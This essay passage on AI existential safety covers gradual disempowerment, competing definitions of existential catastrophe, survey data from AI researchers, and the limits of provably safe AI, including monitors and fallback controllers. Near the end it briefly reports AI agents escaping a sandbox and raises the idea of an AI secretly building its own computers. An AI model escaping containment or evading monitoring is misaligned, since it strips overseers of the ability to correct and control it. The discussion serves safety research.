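*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, puts gradual disempowerment at a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though this is only a guess. The risk would still be serious if the others are large. A 10% chance of a misalignment catastrophe, for example, would imply a 1% chance of gradual disempowerment. The post also argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions and even give people more effective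 control over their situation. In that case, not handing decisions over could be a grave mistake.

The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. *The enrichment paradox* gives a reason to doubt this, since a society just below a sharp threshold would look healthy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up authority. Even if people notice in time, they will have to respond through institutions that are becoming less responsive to them.

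Jedlička objects more generally that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main driver of events and show society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. All the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse, while in real societies people also organize, resist and change course. What people believe about AI can matter as much as what it does, just as a rumor can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička expects the approach of very advanced AI to set off major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

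Jedlička is probably right that there will be opposition, and scenarios that leave it out are less likely to come true as written. But many past movements won concessions because employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers. If AI removes that need, resistance may be effective early on and much less so later. In that case, his point gives people a reason to act while they still have leverage, but not to expect that things will work out.

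### What the wider scope costs

Including these slow, collective routes in existential safety means measuring something much vaguer than whether a model passes a test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The paper acknowledges that scoring requires judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and that a single score does not show how people share influence among themselves. A low score also describes only the present, whereas calling disempowerment permanent means claiming that people will never again have a realistic way to regain their influence.

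Research on how to measure gradual disempowerment is at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* concludes that even for military systems alone, nobody yet has a formal framework that clearly defines it. Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing helpful assistance from harmful displacement and finding the tipping points. A regulator would need to be able to do both before setting any limit. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

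Responsibility also becomes less clear. Each fishing company caused a hundredth of the damage, and each could truthfully say that stopping would have saved the fish for only five more weeks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. According to the paper, much of the work of managing this risk will therefore likely happen downstream of developers, in how society adopts AI and whether people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

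Those are questions about taxes, welfare and labor law, and people already disagree about them for reasons unrelated to extinction. Critch hopes researchers can help by preparing solutions, so companies cannot dismiss a public demand as technically impossible. Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies shape regulations to keep out competitors. He still thought existential safety would probably benefit if more people could make demands of AI companies, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about the danger than a company's staff.

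Some measures avoid much of this dispute. Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment maker, noted in the same discussion that such companies must document every step of development and quality assurance, and that regulators can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Regulators could require the same of companies that build powerful AI systems, without waiting for new research. But each audit would examine only one company's product, and all hundred fishing companies could have passed.

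## What counts as a good outcome

People who want to prevent bad outcomes for society as a whole must first decide which outcomes are bad. Nearly everyone would include human extinction. People agree much less about a comfortable world in which machines make all the decisions, or a pleasant future that is far worse than it could have been.

Four standards are common:

- The survival standard: humanity does not die out. Critch and Krueger used this one in 2020.
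- The OK-outcome standard: no existential catastrophe happens. Bostrom calls any outcome of this kind an "OK outcome". In Ord's terms, humanity keeps its long-term potential.
- The expected-value standard: nothing drastically reduces the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is.
- The near-best standard: the future comes close to the best one achievable. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, argue for this aim in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025.

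The OK outcome is more demanding than it sounds. In 2013 Bostrom listed four ways to miss it. Humanity could die out, stop developing permanently before it masters technology, master technology but end up in a state that is badly flawed and beyond repair, or start well and ruin its prospects later. By "badly flawed" he meant that people realize only a small part of the value they could have had. A peaceful, fairly happy world that permanently wasted nearly all its opportunities might therefore not be OK.

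### Whose survival counts

Even the survival standard needs qualification. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity's extinction is inevitable because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. She also thinks it doesn't matter in itself if Homo sapiens evolves into another species or moves to another planet. Her best definition in terms of extinction is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

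Some outcomes that most people would hate are not extinction in this sense. Intelligent, sentient life from Earth would continue if conscious machines replaced humans and lived well. Greaves accepts that such a replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She says the same of replacement by machines without feelings, provided they create large numbers of other beings who live well. Critch and Krueger, who are concerned with the survival of the human species, count both outcomes as extinction.

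Some people doubt that extinction would be a great loss. It clearly would be if the goodness of a future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. On "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, the loss is less clear, because people who never exist don't miss anything. People who care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, or who think humans do more harm to animals than good to one another, may also doubt that the loss would be great. Greaves observes that even these people probably need a concept of existential catastrophe, since they are likely to regard a permanent world tyranny as one.

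### Judging before and after the event

Greaves uses premature extinction as a benchmark, so an existential catastrophe is any event that is about as bad, or worse, whether or not anyone dies. People can judge how bad an event is ex post, by what it leads to, or ex ante, by what it was reasonable to expect.

In one of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and is very likely to last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. On an ex post definition, the takeover is probably an existential catastrophe, but nobody alive at the time can be sure. Ex post definitions also give odd results. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is later born. If one of those people takes over the world a century later, helping the stranger counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but possibly harmless,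 since nobody could have predicted it and not helping might just as easily have led to a dictator.

On her ex ante definition, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)).

Here E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The threshold α is the share of value that must be lost for the loss to count as catastrophic. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

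Suppose expected value E is 100 before a dictator takes over, extinction is worth 0, a lasting dictatorship is worth 5, and a future in which people overthrow the dictator is worth 100. If the chance of overthrow is 1%, the takeover reduces expected value to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. This loss of about 94% is a catastrophe at either threshold, even if the regime later falls. Greaves would describe the fall as an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

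Ex ante definitions have odd results of their own. Suppose a company releases a system with a 60% chance of killing everyone and no other effect. The release cuts expected value from 100 to 40, so at the 50% threshold it is an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. Suppose instead that the system would triple the value of the future if everyone survived. Expected value then rises to 0.4 × 300, or 120, so the release isn't a catastrophe, although it will probably kill everyone. Someone who finds this unacceptable can't rely on expected value alone. Still, a regulator has to decide before a release, when only ex ante judgments are available.

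Bad news can also look like a catastrophe. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose inner circle knows that nobody can ever overthrow it, while everyone else still has hope. Suppose ordinary people think there is a 20% chance that the dictatorship is permanent. With the same values as before, their estimate of expected value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 100, or 81. If they then discover the truth, the estimate falls to 5, even though the catastrophe was the takeover and the discovery did no damage.

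Greaves therefore distinguishes two ways of working out E(C). "Conditioning" on the discovery means asking how good the future is likely to be, given that people make the discovery. E(C) is then 5, so the discovery counts as a catastrophe. "Counterfactual imaging" means asking what making the discovery would cause. The discovery would not make the regime permanent, so E(C) stays at 81. Greaves prefers imaging for this reason. By the same reasoning, an audit does not make a deployed system more dangerous by revealing how dangerous it already is.

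### Lost potential and lost expected value

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential instead of its expected value. Greaves thinks the two approaches are equivalent once "potential" has a workable definition.

She first considers treating potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, there is a tiny chance that a random quantum fluctuation restores humanity atom by atom. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling leaves the best possible future as good as before, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential.

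Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible, but this reading leaves out some of the main cases that worry people, such as a world dictatorship. A dictatorship is terrible because people won't act that well. If they did, the dictator would presumably resign, so this reading would not count the dictatorship as a loss of potential.

The remaining step is to weigh each future by its probability, which is expected value again. Greaves's argument is persuasive on this point, though Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be permanent, while Greaves's definition requires this only if she adds a condition.

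The expected-value definition can miss a catastrophe that happens through successive losses. Suppose five events each destroy 40% of the remaining expected value. None of them meets the 50% threshold for an existential catastrophe, but together they destroy 92% of the original value. The definition counts this as an existential catastrophe only if one treats the whole series as a single event. The slow routes to disaster that Kasirzadeh describes would need the same treatment.

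### Six cases

The standards lead to different judgments about cases where humanity survives in some form or chooses not to survive. In the table, a digital emulation is a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would.

| Case | Humanity survives | OK outcome | Expected value not drastically reduced | Close to the best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
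| Only digital emulations of humans remain | No, unless emulations count as human | Yes, if they are conscious and free | Depends on how likely they are to be conscious | Possibly |
| Humanity willingly dies out | No | No | No, if future lives add value | No, if future lives add value |
| People live in comfort without control | Yes | Probably not | Depends on how much control is worth | Probably not |
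| A permanent world tyranny | Yes | No | No, if most people live badly | No |
| Survival with vast suffering | Yes | No, if the suffering is permanent | No | No |
| Survival with a small fraction of the possible value | Yes | No, if nobody can ever improve it | Yes, if people had no reason to expect better | No |

The emulation example shows why the choice between ex ante and ex post matters. Suppose everyone moves into computers, and there is a 60% chance that emulations are conscious and live as well as people would have. If they aren't conscious, the future is worthless. Ex ante, the move reduces expected value by 40%, which is not a catastrophe at the 50% threshold, but there is a 40% chance that, ex post, it ended everything of value. A cautious person might want a much lower threshold for an irreversible step.

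Bostrom's and Ord's definitions don't mention consent, so they count even voluntary extinction as a bad outcome. One could reply that humanity's potential includes the freedom to choose extinction. That reply would be stronger if everyone had chosen it, but a species can die out through choices about other things. If couples had one child on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last. Eight billion people would become fewer than a thousand in 23 generations, or roughly 700 years, even if every couple had the number of children it wanted.

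Gradual disempowerment, if it went well, might leave people comfortable but without control. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on why control matters. People who value control for its own sake will think the loss serious however well the machines treat them. Others value it as a way to correct mistakes, and they will worry that people could do nothing if the machines' plans turned out badly. The second reason is easier to share because it doesn't depend on a particular view of the good life.

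Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so it can exclude even enormous suffering if that suffering ends. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates a vast number of people this century, more than could be expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all. The sadist and the victims die, and by 2200 life is back to normal. Expected value falls as much as it would in an extinction, but the definition doesn't cover the case because humanity's potential after 2200 is intact. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and sees some advantage in excluding it, to keep attention on the disasters people fear. Excluding it is a sensible way to focus research, but hard to accept as a judgment about which outcomes are good.

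The last row of the table depends on the point of comparison. Suppose people today can reasonably expect a future worth 10% of the best achievable one, but end up with one worth 8%. They have lost a fifth of what they expected, which is far from catastrophic by Greaves's definition, but by the near-best standard they have missed 92% of what they could have had.

### The argument for settling on survival

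Critch and Krueger chose survival because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. People agree much less about which futures are good if humanity survives, so researchers would find it harder to share the aim of a good future. Critch and Krueger also hope AI will relieve poverty, automate medical research and make clean energy available sooner, and they observe that no one would enjoy these benefits if humanity went extinct. Most of what people want depends on survival, which helps to explain why people agree on it.

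The obvious objection to the survival standard is that four of the six cases meet it, including the permanent tyranny and the vast suffering. The problem is worse if people try to maximize the chance of survival instead of treating survival as a minimum requirement. Suppose a world government with total surveillance would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 9%. Someone who cared only about survival would have to support it, however miserable it made everyone.

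This objection shows that survival is not a complete account of a good outcome, but it doesn't undermine Critch and Krueger's use of survival as a standard for research. Road engineers study how to prevent deaths without thinking that a journey is good just because nobody died. The danger is that lawmakers or companies will later adopt the research standard as their only test. A developer could then claim to have achieved existential safety while helping to build a tyranny.

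The agreement on survival is also a little weaker than it looks, because it depends partly on leaving "survival" vague. Some of the agreement disappears once people have to say whether emulations or conscious machines would count. There is much more agreement about the case that most concerns Critch and Krueger, in which humans die and nobody wanted them to.

### Benefit to everyone

Stuart Russell has proposed a far more ambitious goal, AI that is "provably beneficial" to people. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it is uncertain about at first and learns about from what people do. If the goal is to benefit every person, it is much harder to achieve than survival, and difficulties arise even before anyone attempts a proof.

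Whether humanity survives can be stated precisely only with a definition of humanity and a period of time. To say that everyone benefits, we need a measure of how well each of eight billion people is doing and a baseline for comparison. Suppose a truck driver loses his job to AI but also gets a cancer treatment that AI discovered. He may be better off than he would be in a world without AI, but he is worse off than he would be if the government had also compensated drivers. Whether he has benefited depends on which of those worlds is the baseline, and that choice can't be settled by mathematical proof.

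The word "everyone" causes a further problem, because the claim is false if even one person is worse off. Suppose a disease will kill one person in 1,000, or eight million people worldwide. An AI system designs a vaccine that prevents all these deaths but kills one person in a million. The vaccine cuts each person's risk of death by 99.9%, so everyone benefits ex ante. But it kills 8,000 people, nearly all of whom would have survived without it. The ex post claim is therefore false, although almost nobody would want to ban the vaccine.

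Most large changes harm somebody, so a developer who had to make everyone better off in the end (ex post) could hardly do anything. A developer who only has to improve everyone's expected outcome (ex ante) must estimate each person's prospects, and people will dispute both those estimates and the baseline they are compared with.

Benefit to everyone doesn't imply that humanity survives, unless "everyone" includes future people. Everyone alive today could have a long and happy life thanks to AI and leave no children. If future people count, outcomes are even harder to compare, because AI will affect which of them ever exist.

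Survival and benefit are both hard to prove, but people can define survival without first settling most of moral philosophy. A proof of benefit would be only as good as its definition of benefit, which someone has to supply.

### Who may define "good"

Russell, following the economist John Harsanyi, is inclined to let a machine ignore people's preferences for the suffering of others. Few people would object, but designers who build a machine this way have already decided that some wishes don't count. Other decisions of this kind are more controversial, such as how much weight to give to animals or to people who won't be born for a thousand years.

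Voting wouldn't necessarily settle them. Suppose the world consists of three groups of equal size, choosing between a future that preserves the Earth much as it is, one that settles space, and one in which people live as emulations. Their rankings are:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Preserve Earth | Settle space | Live as emulations | Extinction |
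| B | Settle space | Live as emulations | Preserve Earth | Extinction |
| C | Live as emulations | Preserve Earth | Settle space | Extinction |

Two of the three groups prefer preserving the Earth to settling space, two prefer settling space to living as emulations, and two prefer living as emulations to preserving the Earth. Each future therefore loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three. If the groups vote on Earth against space first, and then on the winner against emulations, they end up as emulations. If they start with space against emulations, they end up preserving the Earth.

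But all three groups rank extinction last. This is the best argument for Critch and Krueger's approach, because people can act together against extinction without agreeing on what they want instead. They could probably also act together against a few other outcomes, such as a permanent tyranny, which hardly anyone wants except those who expect to rule.

A greater worry with the near-best standard is that a developer who believes that most futures waste 90% of the available value, and that it knows how to do better, has a strong reason to impose its own view. A government might reason the same way. But sincere people have made terrible moral mistakes, such as defending slavery, and a mistake imposed through powerful AI could be much harder to correct. Majorities have made such mistakes too, so letting a majority decide doesn't remove the problem, although it at least prevents one small group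 from deciding for everyone.

Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long time reflecting on what to aim for before doing anything irreversible. This would avoid choosing a standard too early, but somebody would have to stop impatient groups from going ahead in the meantime, and whoever had the power to do that might not give it up. Another possibility is to give the Earth to people who want to preserve it and the rest of space to people who want to settle it. Bargains like this leave out anyone with nothing to bargain with, including animals and future people.

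A more modest way round the disagreement is to define existential catastrophe without terms like "good" or "value". Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested to Greaves that this might have advantages, for instance in scientific settings that discourage value judgments. She is not convinced that it would help people who disagree about values, because they would either agree on which events are catastrophes and disagree on how bad those are, or agree on how bad catastrophes are and disagree on which events qualify.

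### Survival multiplied by value

*Better Futures* uses a simple model to compare survival with the quality of the future. S is the probability of survival, which roughly means that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe that would leave almost nothing of value. F is the average value of the future if humanity survives, on a scale where 0 is as bad as extinction and 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is S × F.

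MacAskill's illustrative numbers are an 80% chance of survival and a value of 10% given survival, which makes the expected value 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with no change in the risk of extinction, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the whole risk of extinction.

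The figure of 10% could apply even to a future in which people are free, rich and at peace. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in the series that such a society could lose most of the achievable value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating vast numbers of digital minds. Suppose the value of a future is the product of six factors, including how it treats digital minds and how it uses the resources of space. A society that gets each factor 70% right achieves only about 12% of the best possible value (0.7 to the sixth power).

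Much depends on that multiplication. Many people think that a future with billions of happy, free people would be nearly as good as a future can be, and that adding galaxies full of happy people would make little difference. If F is 90%, making survival certain gains 0.18, more than twice the 0.08 gained by perfecting the future. So the factor of 36 comes mainly from an ethical view, which people can reject without disputing any prediction about AI.

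Some futures can also be terrible even when the average is positive. Suppose half the surviving futures are worth 40% and the other half are worth −20%, because they contain more suffering than happiness. F is still 10%. Turning the bad half into futures worth nothing would raise F to 20% and double the expected value, without making any good future better. People should then perhaps concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes instead of aiming for the best.

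The extra futures in which humanity survives because of a policy may not be of average value. Suppose a policy raises S from 80% to 90%. If the extra surviving futures are worth the usual 10%, the gain is 0.01. But if humanity only just survives in them, under the reckless leaders who caused the danger, they might be worth 2%. The gain would then be 0.002, and F would fall to about 9.1%. The formula S × F remains correct, but it is a mistake to change one number and assume the other stays the same.

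The factor of 36 also compares eliminating all risk with perfecting the future, and nobody can do either. The practical question is how much a given effort achieves. If a billion dollars could reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points, the gain would be 0.005. The same money would have to raise F by about 0.6 percentage points to match this. There is no obvious way to tell whether F had risen by that much, whereas people at least know some of the things that make extinction more likely.

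Another argument for putting survival first is that people can improve a mediocre future later only if they survive. MacAskill replies that early decisions may be very hard to reverse, particularly if advanced AI allows whoever is in power to enforce their rules indefinitely. His reply is convincing about permanent institutions but less so about ordinary moral mistakes, which people have sometimes corrected over a few generations.

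Critch's wider definition of existential safety can cover AI that makes the future drastically worse without requiring AI to make the future ideal, even if losing 90% of the achievable value is comparable to extinction. The definition concerns risks that AI poses, so a future that would have been mediocre without AI is not a failure of AI safety.

### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace has led surveys asking AI researchers about outcomes like these in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods. Respondents assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

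In the 2016 results that Critch and Krueger quote, the median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. These add up to 60%, but the neutral outcome doesn't necessarily account for the other 40%, because medians for separate answers need not add up to 100%.

In a 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many researchers therefore neither expect disaster nor rule it out.

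These answers cannot provide a value for F in MacAskill's model, because the survey's example of an extremely good outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing, and a future worth 10% of the best achievable could easily include that.

Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and Grace's team published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, reports the answers to a separate question, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

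This question is closest to the OK-outcome standard because it includes disasters that people survive, so the 18.3% is not a probability of extinction. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts as a severe loss of power. Two people with the same expectations about AI could therefore answer differently if one of them leaves out a comfortable life under machine rule because they think it would be fine.

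The answers vary widely. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers gave a figure of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a bit far, since half gave at least 10%, but an outsider can't simply adopt the expert view when the experts differ by a factor of 25 or more.

The survey results call for caution for other reasons too. The team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. The two questions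 are nearly the same, so the 56-year gap suggests that many answers about the distant future are loose guesses.

A newer but much smaller poll of 103 researchers, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, shows a similar mixture of hope and worry. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. The 9.7% is a share of respondents, so it can't be compared with the 10% median in Grace's survey, which is a probability.

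Most researchers worry more about other harms than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI that helps spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, around 70% said the same about authoritarian control of populations and about growing inequality, and 46% said so about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about harms that are nearly certain.

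In the 2024 survey, 72% of the researchers wanted more research on AI safety, but they were divided over how fast AI should develop. For the next five years, 34% felt most optimistic about faster development, 34% about slower and 29% about the current pace.

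## What a guarantee of safety would be, and how far one can be had

Experts disagree too much about AI for their estimates to show that a particular system is safe, and tests show only how it behaved in the situations tested. Some researchers therefore want mathematical proof. A guarantee of safety is a proof that a system will not cause a specified harm, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it will. Either kind holds only under stated assumptions.

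### The parts of a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest proposal, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

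The certificate guarantees that if the world behaves as the model describes, the system will meet the specification, or will meet it with at least a certain probability. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker result, an estimate that approaches the true probability as the verifier gets more computing time but may be wrong at any given time.

A full proof has a large advantage over testing because it covers every input the model allows, including inputs no tester thought of, so it holds even if the system can recognize a test. By contrast, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

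Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a 100-liter water tank, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. According to the world model, the pump adds at most 5 liters a minute, people may draw off any amount, and no water gets in any other way. Once a minute, a simple switch between the AI and the pump checks the level and lets the pump run for the next minute only if the tank holds 95 liters or less. The proof that the tank never overflows has two cases. If the tank holds 95 liters or less, a minute of pumping brings it to 100 at most. If it holds more, the pump stays off and the level can't rise.

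This proof depends only on the switch, so it works for any AI, however opaque. The model allows everything that can really happen, and possibly much more, so it does not have to predict how much water people will use. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

Now suppose the lid cracks and rain gets in. The proof is still valid, but the tank can overflow. Engineers could revise the model to allow for a liter of rain a minute, but then no rule for the pump would be enough, because rain alone could fill a tank that nobody was using. They would have to add a drain before they could prove that the tank won't overflow.

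According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each minute. The guaranteed probability of safety is 99.86% for a day, 59% for a year and about 0.5% for ten years. The tank may well be much safer than that, since not every error causes an overflow, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

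### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the bolder claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They want powerful AI to consist of "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that can run nothing else. If terrorists tried to make a virus with AI, the chips running the AI, the DNA synthesis machine and any drones involved would each work only if given a proof of safety.

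Their argument has four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every case its assumptions allow has a proof from those assumptions.
2. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. So humanity needs technology for which a proof of safety exists.

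However, a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A computer with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 possible states. If it is safe in all of them, checking every state would prove it, but nobody could finish. So the lack of a known proof is no sign that a system is flawed. The theorem is also about statements in a formal language, and doesn't establish whether they describe a real DNA machine correctly.

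Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument for obtaining the proof explicitly. A clever adversary can fake evidence and manipulate people's beliefs, but it can't prove a falsehood. This is a good reason to prefer proofs where people can get them, but it doesn't show that other methods must fail. Calling proof the only guaranteed solution is nearly true by definition.

They compare their plan with drug regulation, and in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds. But drug regulators rely on trials, which produce statistical estimates, so the comparison supports asking developers for numbers more than asking them for proofs.

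### From the model to the world

A proof that a system is safe relies on a model of the world, and that model can differ from the world just as a test sandbox can. The engineers in the grain example could have proved their agents safe in a model of the old market and still learned nothing about a market full of agents.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) illustrates this point with the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

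Dickson thinks the threats that matter most are too complicated to model. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly describes such proofs as wildly beyond the state of the art.

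One commenter objected that nobody had proposed the task Dickson criticized, since a DNA machine only has to refuse to make certain pathogens. Both have a point, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes both tasks. One passage describes a machine that provably can't make particular pathogens, which seems feasible because it requires little more than a reliable comparison with a list. Another describes a system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against the second system, which would be needed against a new pathogen designed by AI.

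*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by a co-author of the proposal, replies to several critics that a model doesn't have to be exact, or start from complete data, as long as it is sound. For example, a model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. The reply also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them.

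The reply is right about the tank, where the cautious model still allowed a useful pump. For something as complicated as an economy, a model that covered everything people might do would probably include disasters whatever the AI did, so the verifier would reject every plan. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. That dismissal is too sweeping, but advocates have not yet produced a useful over-approximation for a system that deals with society at large.

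Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more ingenious defense, arguing that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the consequences of only one plan, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful one. The defense also doesn't cover disasters that nobody plans, such as the collapse of the fishery.

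Researchers disagree even about whether current physics is reliable enough to support a proof of safety. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are reliable under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Physics is probably the smallest of the difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

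### Monitors and fallbacks

Since the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use for signs of error in the model. If the tank's level rises while the pump is off, the model is missing something, and a backup system should take over. The commenter who found over-approximations laughable thinks such monitoring is excellent but would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That isn't quite fair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitoring checks whether it is.

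Developers can also verify a system for a short period and require a new proof before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but the model behind it can still be wrong. If each daily certificate for the tank has a 99.86% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold for a year is only 59%, unless people find and correct errors along the way.

Under another design, an advanced AI is free to act as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead. This suits a chemical plant, where the trusted controller can close the valves. The design requires a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it. Once an AI is prepotent, people by definition have no such fallback, so the design is useful only if it prevents prepotence.

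Dickson adds that even with a flawless proof about a DNA machine, a customer can't easily tell whether her machine matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can check even less. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival countries could rely on shared proofs without trusting one another, as nuclear treaties rely on verification. The comparison is apt, but nuclear verification involves inspectors, and Dickson expects that proofs about AI would need intensive inspections too.

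### Saying what counts as harm

The verifier checks only whether a system meets its specification. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, but much harder to specify that an AI must not harm anyone.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a starting definition of harm, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient by amputating an infected leg. If the default is a healthy life and an antibiotic would have saved the leg, the surgeon did harm. If the default is death from the infection, she didn't. Somebody therefore has to choose the default and put a value on each outcome, and these are much the same choices that make benefit to everyone hard to prove.

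A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may stop being a good measure once people make it a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a city that judged its traffic system by the number of reported accidents might end up with a system that made accidents hard to report. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications may have to be very accurate for AI systems that are good at planning.

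Harm to strangers is especially hard to specify. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program that sends normal requests to a database on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. Proving that this can't happen would require knowing every system the program might touch. For the same reason, proving that each fishing company's system is safe would require a model of the other 99 companies.

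Omohundro's answer in the same discussion is to concentrate on infrastructure. People can prove that cryptography doesn't leak keys, or that a chip runs only approved programs, without defining everything an AI might do wrong. This seems the most promising use of the approach. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping from a sandbox, and proving that a sandbox has no way out is a far smaller task than proving that the agents inside it are harmless. But another commenter pointed out that an AI could also build its own computers somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this problem is potentially huge.

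### Whether verification can keep up

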